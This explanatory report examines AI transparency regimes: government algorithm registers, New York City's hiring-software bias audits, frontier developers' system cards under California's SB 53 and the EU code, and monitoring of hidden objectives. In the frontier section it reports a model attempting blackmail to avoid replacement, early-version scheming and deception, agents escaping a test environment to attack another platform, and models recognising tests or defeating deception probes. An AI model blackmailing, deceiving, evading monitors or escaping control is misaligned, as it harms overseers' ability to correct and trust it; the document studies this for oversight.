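Nobody has to register systems until December 2027, because the duty depends on the high-risk rules, which were postponed. The exemption for systems already on the market will also leave large gaps in the database. An investigator who does not find a hiring program there in 2028 will not know whether its provider broke the law or started selling it before the rules applied.

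### Counting what is missing

The number of entries in a register is weak evidence of its completeness. The Dutch register grew by 37% in nine months, but its coverage could have improved a great deal if the number of algorithms in use barely changed, or fallen if that number doubled. Finding out which happened requires an independent count, as with the bank's loan log. The Dutch audit office's 5% figure was informative because the office compared the register with a separate estimate of the AI systems in use.

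Procurement records could supply such a count for software that governments buy. The finance staff who pay suppliers are usually not the people who fill in transparency templates, and a supplier has good reason to ensure its contract is on file. An auditor could search contract notices and invoices for AI products, ask each department which of them meet the register's criteria, and check for matching entries. Computer Weekly made a rough version of this comparison between the UK's small number of records and the government's "hundreds of AI-related contracts". The gap may mean that records are missing, but one contract can cover five tools or none, and many of the tools will be for internal use.

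With two lists, an auditor can also estimate how many tools are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

Here n₁ is the number of purchased tools in the register, n₂ is the number of tools in the procurement records that ought to be registered, and m is the number on both lists. Suppose the register has 90 purchased tools and the auditor finds 80 in the procurement records, of which 30 are also in the register. The estimated total is 90 × 80 / 30, or 240, so the register covers about 38%. The two lists together contain 140 different tools, so around 100 are probably on neither.

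The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a tool more likely to be on the other. This is probably wrong, because a well-run department will tend both to label its contracts clearly and to file its records. If so, the overlap is larger than the formula assumes and the estimate is too low, so 240 is better read as a minimum.

Procurement records also miss tools that nobody bought separately. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) describes a registered algorithm that takes information from an online application form "to automatically rule out" people who do not qualify. The authority's own experts built it, so there may never have been a contract for it. A supplier can also add an AI feature to software a department already uses, through an update at no extra cost. To find such tools, an auditor would have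 to inspect the software or interview its users.

### What to keep confidential

There are good reasons to keep some entries short. If a department published exactly how it detects fraud in grant applications, fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. The UK policy also mentions national security, intellectual property and commercial sensitivity. It asks departments to publish whatever they would release if someone requested the full record under freedom of information law. Usually this means replacing a detail with a broader description, such as the type of data a tool uses instead of the individual sources. New York's confidential summaries have a different justification, which is that a developer might record fewer concerns about its own models if it had to publish them all.

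But confidentiality can also help an organisation hide a bad system. On trade secrets, the UK policy warns that using the commercial exemption too broadly would defeat the purpose of the standard. It says companies that sell software for decisions about the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency", and tells departments to make this clear when they invite bids. Publication has already helped in Utah, where the state changed Doctronic's drug list in response to outside criticism.

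The EU's secure section is the hardest case because police have the strongest reasons to keep a system secret, even from a person it wrongly matches with a suspect, who has the strongest reason to know about it. That person may never learn of the error and so may never complain, and has to rely on national authorities to inspect the entries without being asked.

Governments should be able to keep such details secret while disclosing how much they withhold. The UK policy lets a department omit a tool whose existence it could not publicly confirm, and does not require anyone to publish the number of tools omitted for this reason. A single total for the whole of government would reveal very little sensitive information. If the National Audit Office could also inspect the withheld records, the public would have some assurance that departments were using the exemption only for the few cases it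 was written for.

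## Published bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Most public registers list systems without giving their test results, but New York City requires some employers to publish test results for their hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses certain software to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must post a summary on its website. The city keeps no central collection of these audits, so anyone comparing them has to search each employer's website.

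### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to help decide whom to hire or promote, including at the screening stage. But the software must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the employer must rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a different conclusion.

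The supermarket chain's applicant ranker would probably meet this definition if the chain used it in New York. Recruiters open only the top 200 of 4,000 applications, so the score alone decides what happens to the other 3,800. If they read all 4,000 and treated the score as one of five equal considerations, the law would not apply to the same software. (Under the EU's AI Act it would be high-risk either way.)

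DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets out what auditors and employers must do. The auditor must work out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The published summary gives these results, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify applicants who live in the city and say which characteristics the tool assesses; a general notice on the careers page is enough.

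Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But Local Law 144 allows an employer to keep using a tool after poor audit results, although discrimination law may require the employer to stop.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each summary is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another, the first group's ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. For tools that only give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

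A ratio of 0.60 is a good reason to investigate. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap with 100 people in each group, but it easily could if three of ten people were selected from one group and five of ten from the other. The ratio does not show the cause. The tool may be giving people lower scores for something irrelevant, or more people in the second group may have had the required licence. A ratio near 1 does not prove that a tool is fair either, since picking applicants at random would usually produce the same result.

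Under the 0.8 threshold, a small gap in selection rates can also fail while a much larger one passes. Fred Oswald of Rice University gave an example in his comment on the city's draft rule, published in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). Selecting 1.5% of one group and 2% of another breaks the four-fifths rule with a gap of half a percentage point, while selecting 76% and 95% meets it with a gap of 19 points.

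Another commenter, Liz O'Sullivan of the audit firm Parity, warned that good results in nursing could hide discrimination in engineering. The invented figures below show how.

| | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Engineering | 40 of 200 (20%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| Both together | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

An audit of the combined figures would show impact ratios of 1.00 for women and 0.81 for men, so the tool would satisfy the four-fifths rule even though it selects female engineers at half the rate of male engineers. DCWP allows auditors to combine data this way, even from several employers hiring for different jobs.

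### Looking for the audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a determined job seeker could find employers' audit reports and notices to applicants. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

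The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email. The sample was also weighted towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and 124 of the 391 had no opening in the city at the time. But the results were hardly better for the 267 with openings, where the students found 14 audits and 12 notices.

Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. They did not conclude that the remaining employers had broken the law, and they listed seven possible explanations. The employer may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover the one it has, or may have sent its notices privately. It may never have heard of the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have put the documents on an obscure page, or paid for an audit and chosen not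 to publish it. Some of these are lawful and others probably are not, but a job seeker cannot tell from the employer's website which one applies.

There is some evidence that employers withhold audits. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. An employer could see withholding as the cheaper risk because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

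Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed were below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The two results are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. Employers do publish some unfavourable figures, but nobody knows how many they withhold.

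### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits, describe the method in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read DCWP's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies' published audits.

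DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Because both teams reviewed the same companies, the difference probably reflects how closely they looked more than what the companies had done.

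The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so neither review tested employers that had published no audits.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations and, not surprisingly, received very few, since 75% of the Comptroller's test calls never reached the agency. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. DCWP's guide also asks people to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a complaints system with these problems could not have produced much evidence.

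DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all of the potential violations.

The city has since given DCWP more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Commissioner Sam Levine made algorithmic decision-making one of his priorities in his first ten months, and that DCWP has a new research and analytics division. Much of the activity it describes concerns prices, fees and subscriptions, so the effect on hiring software is uncertain. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study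 of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### What auditors have to work with

Even careful auditors may lack the data they need for a good audit. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, many of whom carried out or supported these audits. Most employers rent their hiring software, and the law puts no duties on the vendors. Auditors therefore had to persuade vendors to release data, and one auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party". Non-disclosure agreements sometimes got in the way too.

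Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected reported missing data of this kind. To see how much it could matter, they calculated the range within which a group's true selection rate must lie:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Here a is the number of known applicants from the group, s is the number of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. In the earlier example, a is 100 and s is 30. If another 40 applicants left the question blank, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 30/140 (21%) to 70/140 (50%). If the other group's rate stays at 50%, the first group's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.43 to 1.00. By this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that it is extreme to assume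 every unknown applicant belongs to one group. When they assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as known ones, the figure was 28%.

Some auditors guessed at missing demographic data. One interviewee described a client that had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male. Others inferred race or sex from names, which DCWP forbids. Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, but DCWP sets no standards for it. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores.

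An employer can rely on an audit that pools several companies' data if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. If that employer sets a much higher pass mark than the others, the published ratio may not reflect its own hiring.

Auditors also have a great deal of freedom in choosing which data to use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the law lets them leave out some historical data, such as data from particular periods, as long as the summary discloses the omission. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

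That freedom matters more because the employer usually chooses and pays the auditor. DCWP's rules bar auditors who work for the employer or vendor, helped develop the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. But DCWP does not approve auditors, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. Many interviewees had audited companies they already knew, and some also sold them advice, which could pay better than the audit. Two thought the fee might compromise independence, while another argued that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and therefore the audits. Both views seem reasonable, but US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and the case for a similar rule here is strong. The city could go further by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself,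 so that employers could not shop for a lenient auditor.

### Reasons for a narrow rule

In the public comments that Groves and colleagues analysed, employers and vendors called the rules too broad and burdensome and asked the city to limit the law's coverage by keeping the "substantially assist" test. Civil society groups wanted to remove the test because they expected employers to declare themselves exempt. One commenter on the 2022 draft feared that terms such as "data analytics" would extend the rules to software that nobody would normally call AI. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, objected that the ten-day notice period would prolong staff shortages. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a year.

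DCWP's 2023 guide gives no reason for the narrow definition, but it says DCWP left the rules for test data open to allow "flexibility and development of best practices". The city had a legal reason to regulate employers instead of vendors, because many vendors are outside its jurisdiction. There is a decent argument for the narrow definition, since auditing a score that recruiters barely use costs money and reveals little about who gets hired. An employer that wants to avoid the audit can give the score less weight.

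### Recording the decision that the law does not apply

Wright and colleagues blame null compliance mainly on the employer's power to decide whether the law covers its tool. The replies to their emails support this, since 23 of the 26 employers that responded said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

But discretion is only part of the explanation. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law cover any system that produces a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. Even then, a job seeker would not know whether an employer with no published audit had such a system. Discretion also does not explain most of the potential violations the Comptroller found, because those companies had already published audits.

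Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's later audit found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. If the audit is right, the city could have asked employers which tools they used and determined whether they complied, which outsiders could not do by searching the web.

A written record of each coverage decision would help both. DLA Piper already advises employers to list all their hiring software and analyse how they weigh each tool's output, but a private list does not help an applicant. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a covered tool. The city could also require them to register any tool they consider exempt that scores, ranks or filters applicants. Each entry would list the tool's name and version, the jobs it is used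 for, the other criteria and their weights, who decided it was exempt, and when. DCWP could publish the employer, the tool and the claimed exemption, and keep the weights confidential.

Such an entry would be just another declaration unless the employer also kept the scores and hiring decisions needed to check it. If the entry says that the score is one of five equal factors, an inspector could look at applicants who scored low but did well on the other four. If almost none of them got an interview, the score probably counted for more than the employer admitted. DCWP could find employers that registered nothing by comparing the entries with vendors' customer lists or employers' software contracts, much as procurement records can expose gaps in a government register.

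Employers would probably object that a written account of how they use a score could become evidence in a discrimination case, and the city cannot protect them from federal law. The city would need to make registration compulsory and check for missing entries, because the employers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason not to file.

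## Transparency reports from frontier AI developers

Under New York City's hiring law, readers get a few ratios and, in principle, an independent auditor's work. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models publish far more about their products, but mostly write it themselves. They usually release a transparency report, known as a system card, with each major model. Developers began doing this voluntarily, but California has required parts of it since January 2026. The EU requires a related set of documents that the public mostly cannot see.

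### Sorting the statements in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) covers models that newer ones have surpassed, but it is a good example because Anthropic included several results that made its product look bad. The table groups five of the card's statements by what supports them.

| Statement | Support | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
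| Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of a fictional scenario in which a company planned to replace it | An outsider can test this by writing a similar scenario | That the scenario was typical of those Anthropic tried |
| Anthropic's web crawler obeys websites' requests not to copy them | A site's owner can test this from her own server logs | That the crawler treats other sites the same way |
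| An early version of Opus 4 schemed and deceived at high rates | Apollo Research, an evaluator that Anthropic invited, found this and advised against releasing that version | That later training fixed the problem |
| People planning how to acquire a bioweapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone | Anthropic's word | The choice of participants, tasks and grading |
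| Anthropic had strengthened its security against theft of the model | Anthropic's word | Nearly all of it |

Apollo's finding is the most persuasive of the five because it was unfavorable to Anthropic, which had invited Apollo's evaluation and still published the finding. But Apollo had tested an early version. The claim that mattered to customers, that the released version was better, was based mainly on Anthropic's own tests.

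Tests by outsiders also have limits. Ordinary users get a model with its safeguards switched on, so they cannot easily repeat a test of what it would do without them. Invited evaluators can sometimes come closer to repeating such a test. Seth and Sankarapu list four organisations that test models before release, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluated more than 30 frontier models in 2024 and 2025. These organisations mostly see the models' outputs and have little access to their internal workings. They test under voluntary agreements, so a developer can decide whom to invite and which version to show them.

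### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the same thresholds as New York's RAISE Act. These are 10^26 computing operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer. The duties below come from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Document | Who writes it | When | Who can read it |
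|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | Anyone |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

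A developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law does not set the thresholds or require any outside assessment. A July 2025 version of the bill included third-party assessments, according to a California Assembly analysis, and would have covered companies with revenue above $100 million.

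The framework matters mainly because a large developer must then follow it. A company that promises a particular test before every release breaks the law if it skips that test. This obligation also gives companies a reason to promise little, because "We will run appropriate evaluations" is much harder to breach than "We will run these six tests and publish the scores".

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report need only contain basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outsiders took part, and other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,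 or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A card could therefore omit a bias test or a study of users' mental health without breaching this part of the law.

A developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available for others to use, so a model kept for the company's own staff needs no public report, however capable it is. The confidential summaries are supposed to cover such models, but a company summarizes only the assessments it has carried out, and California exempts the summaries from public-records requests.

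SB 53 allows developers to redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than an unexplained redaction because an investigator can later ask for the full version. But the law does not make anyone responsible for comparing the two versions.

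Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. An overconfident system card might therefore be lawful, unless its writers knew it was wrong.

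Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalties apply only to large developers, and $1 million is 0.2% of the smallest such developer's revenue. A smaller company that publishes a false safety claim about an equally powerful model breaks SB 53 but faces no penalty under it, though other laws might apply.

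### Who may report a violation

Nobody routinely inspects developers under SB 53, so the attorney general will probably learn of hidden violations mostly from employees. A company may not prevent or punish disclosures by a "covered employee" to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

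If an employee sues for retaliation, she must first show that her report probably contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in a report.

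However, a covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices that someone has deleted a bad test result may not. In July 2025 the bill still protected "employees and contractors", according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

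"Illusion" seems too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, and SB 53 expressly preserves those rights. The gap is widest for dangers that break no law, and there could be many of those when a company writes its own framework.

### The EU's version is longer and mostly confidential

The EU's AI Act puts separate mandatory duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Those that sign the code fill in a standard form with details including the model's design, its training data and the computing power and energy used. Companies that build products on the model receive part of this information, and the AI Office can ask for the rest.

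For the most capable models, the code adds a safety framework and a safety report on each model. The AI Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and sets no minimum revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these regimes up to June 2026, warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have often obstructed legislation.

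The developer must send the safety report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, with a short extension in some cases. It must justify in the report its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. SB 53 only requires a developer to disclose the extent to which it involved such evaluators.

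The EU's rules give the public less information than California's. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A European journalist who wants to know how a company assessed the risk of losing control of its model may therefore have to rely on the report it published for California. Californian officials might learn more from the version in Brussels than from the published one. The EU can also impose much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

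### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to compare how much developers disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough detail.

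In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues gave AI companies an average score of 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The largest frontier developers scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how their models were used and what effects they had after release.

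The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so nearly all of a year's progress seems to have been lost. Part of the fall may be real, but the 2025 edition also added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

A company's score can change substantially just because the index changes its indicators. Suppose a company satisfied 60 indicators in 2024 and discloses the same information in 2025. The index replaces 40 indicators, of which the company had satisfied 30, and the company satisfies only 10 of the new ones. Its score falls to 60 − 30 + 10 = 40. A fair test of the trend would use only companies and indicators that appear in both years. Changing the indicators is still reasonable, because companies learn to satisfy old ones and new questions become important.

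A high score does not mean that a model is safe. A company gets the point for explaining a test whether the model passed or failed, so it could score high with a dangerous model or low with a fairly harmless one. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that customers can learn a lot about its models, but weak evidence about what those models might do.

### Alleged breaches and a lawsuit

Outsiders have already used published frameworks to accuse a company of breaking its promises. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first such allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had crossed OpenAI's threshold for high cybersecurity risk. The nonprofit argued that crossing this threshold required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI did not appear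 to have them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the nonprofit had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, and it believed that this one could not. OpenAI may have always meant this, but it is hard to hold a company to a rule when the company explains what the rule means on the day it might have broken it. If the explanation amounts to a material change, SB 53 requires the company to publish the modified framework and justify the change.

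The next dispute is easier for an outsider to judge. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which said the company would assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and give it a tier from one to three in each category. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and the Midas Project counts three violations.

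OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The cards are public and do not include the tiers, so the dispute is over what the omission means. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them. The four categories are the same four that the EU's code singles out, so the tiers could be in reports sent to the AI Office. Even then, SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment made under the framework. If OpenAI never assigned tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. Its best defence is probably that the Preparedness results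 cover the same risks, which might work for cyberattacks and weapons. Harmful manipulation may not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but loss of control plainly can, and the defence looks weak for that category.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different matter, a July incident in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models robustly and test them in secure environments, when it had failed to follow its own internal policies. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public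 Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified.

No court has tested these allegations. The state reports that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the attorney general, with legal powers and a specific event to investigate, has had this much trouble getting details, a reader of system cards has little chance of learning them. The cards might not have mentioned these events at all, because the agents ran on unreleased experimental versions.

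OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might be partly sincere and might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

### Can tests of behaviour support these claims?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests are not enough to verify the most important safety claims, even if a developer publishes every test it ran and an invited evaluator confirms every score. Behavioural tests examine what a model does, and most tests in a system card are of this kind. They work well for showing that an ability is present, since a model that breaks into a test network without help has shown that it can. They also work for measuring bias or reliability on specified inputs. They work badly for showing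 that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, because a model may conceal it during testing.

Seth and Sankarapu called the mismatch between the evidence a rule presupposes and the evidence an independent checker can get an "audit gap". They ranked access to a model on a scale from observing its outputs, through reading documents and inspecting some of its internals, to full access or a state's legal powers. They compared the access that 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks seem to presuppose with what independent evaluators usually have. They concluded that none of the instruments they assessed closes the gap for all of its claims, and put SB 53 in the worst category.

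Their logical point is right for a model that hides perfectly. Most models presumably do not, and then a passed test is some evidence. If p is the probability before testing that a model has a hidden objective, and d is the chance that the tests would expose one, the probability after a clean result (assuming no false alarms) is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability p that a model has a hidden objective is 10%, and the probability d that tests would expose it is 60%. A clean result then lowers p to about 4%. If the model usually recognises tests and behaves well in them, so that d is only 5%, a clean result lowers p only to about 9.5%. A system card with 100 clean results may therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on d, which nobody knows. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from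 real use, which suggests that d may be falling for the tests that developers now run.

The paper is less convincing about what "governance now demands". SB 53 requires a developer to describe its methods, follow them and summarise the results, which an outsider with access to company records could check. It does not require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can comply with the letter of such a law without its underlying safety claim being verified, and that their ratings involve judgement. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. SB 53 was one of only four entries they checked against the original legal text, so their ratings of the other 17 deserve some caution.

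As a remedy, they propose looking inside the model. An independent verifier would use protected hardware to reproduce three kinds of evidence. The first comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal numbers and look for patterns associated with, for example, deception. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. For the second, the verifier would switch off parts of the model to see whether they cause the behaviour. For the third, it would compare the model before and after safety training. Minimum scores would be fixed in advance, and the verifier would have to publish the outcome even if the evidence failed to reproduce.

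This is worth trying, partly because Seth and Sankarapu specify results that would change their minds, such as ordinary tests routinely catching hidden objectives before release. But their example of a suitable claim is that a model refuses to help make biological weapons, and testers can already check that fairly well by asking the model. The claim that a model has no hidden objective is much harder to express in a form their verifier could test. They consider the full method only partly feasible today, mainly for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and not yet feasible for the largest models. They also concede that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe, which would make the new evidence as fragile as the old.

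California's lawsuit against OpenAI mainly alleges that the test environment was insecure, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of an escape, and that it learned of the attack from the victim. An auditor could investigate all of this with server logs, access records and interviews, without having to understand the model's internals. Many claims in safety frameworks likewise concern what the company does, and outsiders cannot check them mainly because they lack access.

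### The case for trusting first

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and colleagues, defends California's SB 53. Policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and his colleagues see SB 53 as a way to get better evidence in the meantime. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check their claims. The approach has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

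This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants every claim proved before a law requires developers to report it. The missing risk tiers show how disclosure can work without such proof. People could notice them only because OpenAI had to publish a framework, and they did not need access to the model to do so.

But SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, and the law gives it no power to inspect a company, demand the full assessment or test a model. The attorney general can sue, but first has to suspect a violation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) first outlined the approach for the governor. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, quotes that report's warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient", which the report illustrated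 with the tobacco industry, and its call for independent ways to verify companies' claims. ARI concluded that without a strong requirement for such verification, the state might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

Singer and his colleagues agree that California should go further than SB 53. They want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, which other parts of the law cover. They therefore disagree with ARI mostly about how good a start the law is.

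Some of them also have a stake in the answer. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and contributed to the new one, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen, one of the writers, is at the Office of Emergency Services, which has to carry out much of the law. The Carnegie report discloses these moves and states that all three had finished their work on it beforehand. Few people understand frontier AI regulation, so companies and agencies unsurprisingly hire them, and the argument should be judged on its merits. Still, some of the people best placed to judge whether companies deserve this much trust now work for those companies. An assessment by someone who has no such ties and can see the confidential summaries would be more useful than either side's case.

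## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Companies that make or operate automated vehicles in the United States have less choice about what to disclose than frontier AI developers, who mostly choose what to publish about their models. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required automated vehicle companies to report certain crashes on a standard form, and it publishes most of what they file. One company, Cruise, has admitted to filing a false report.

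### Who reports, and how quickly

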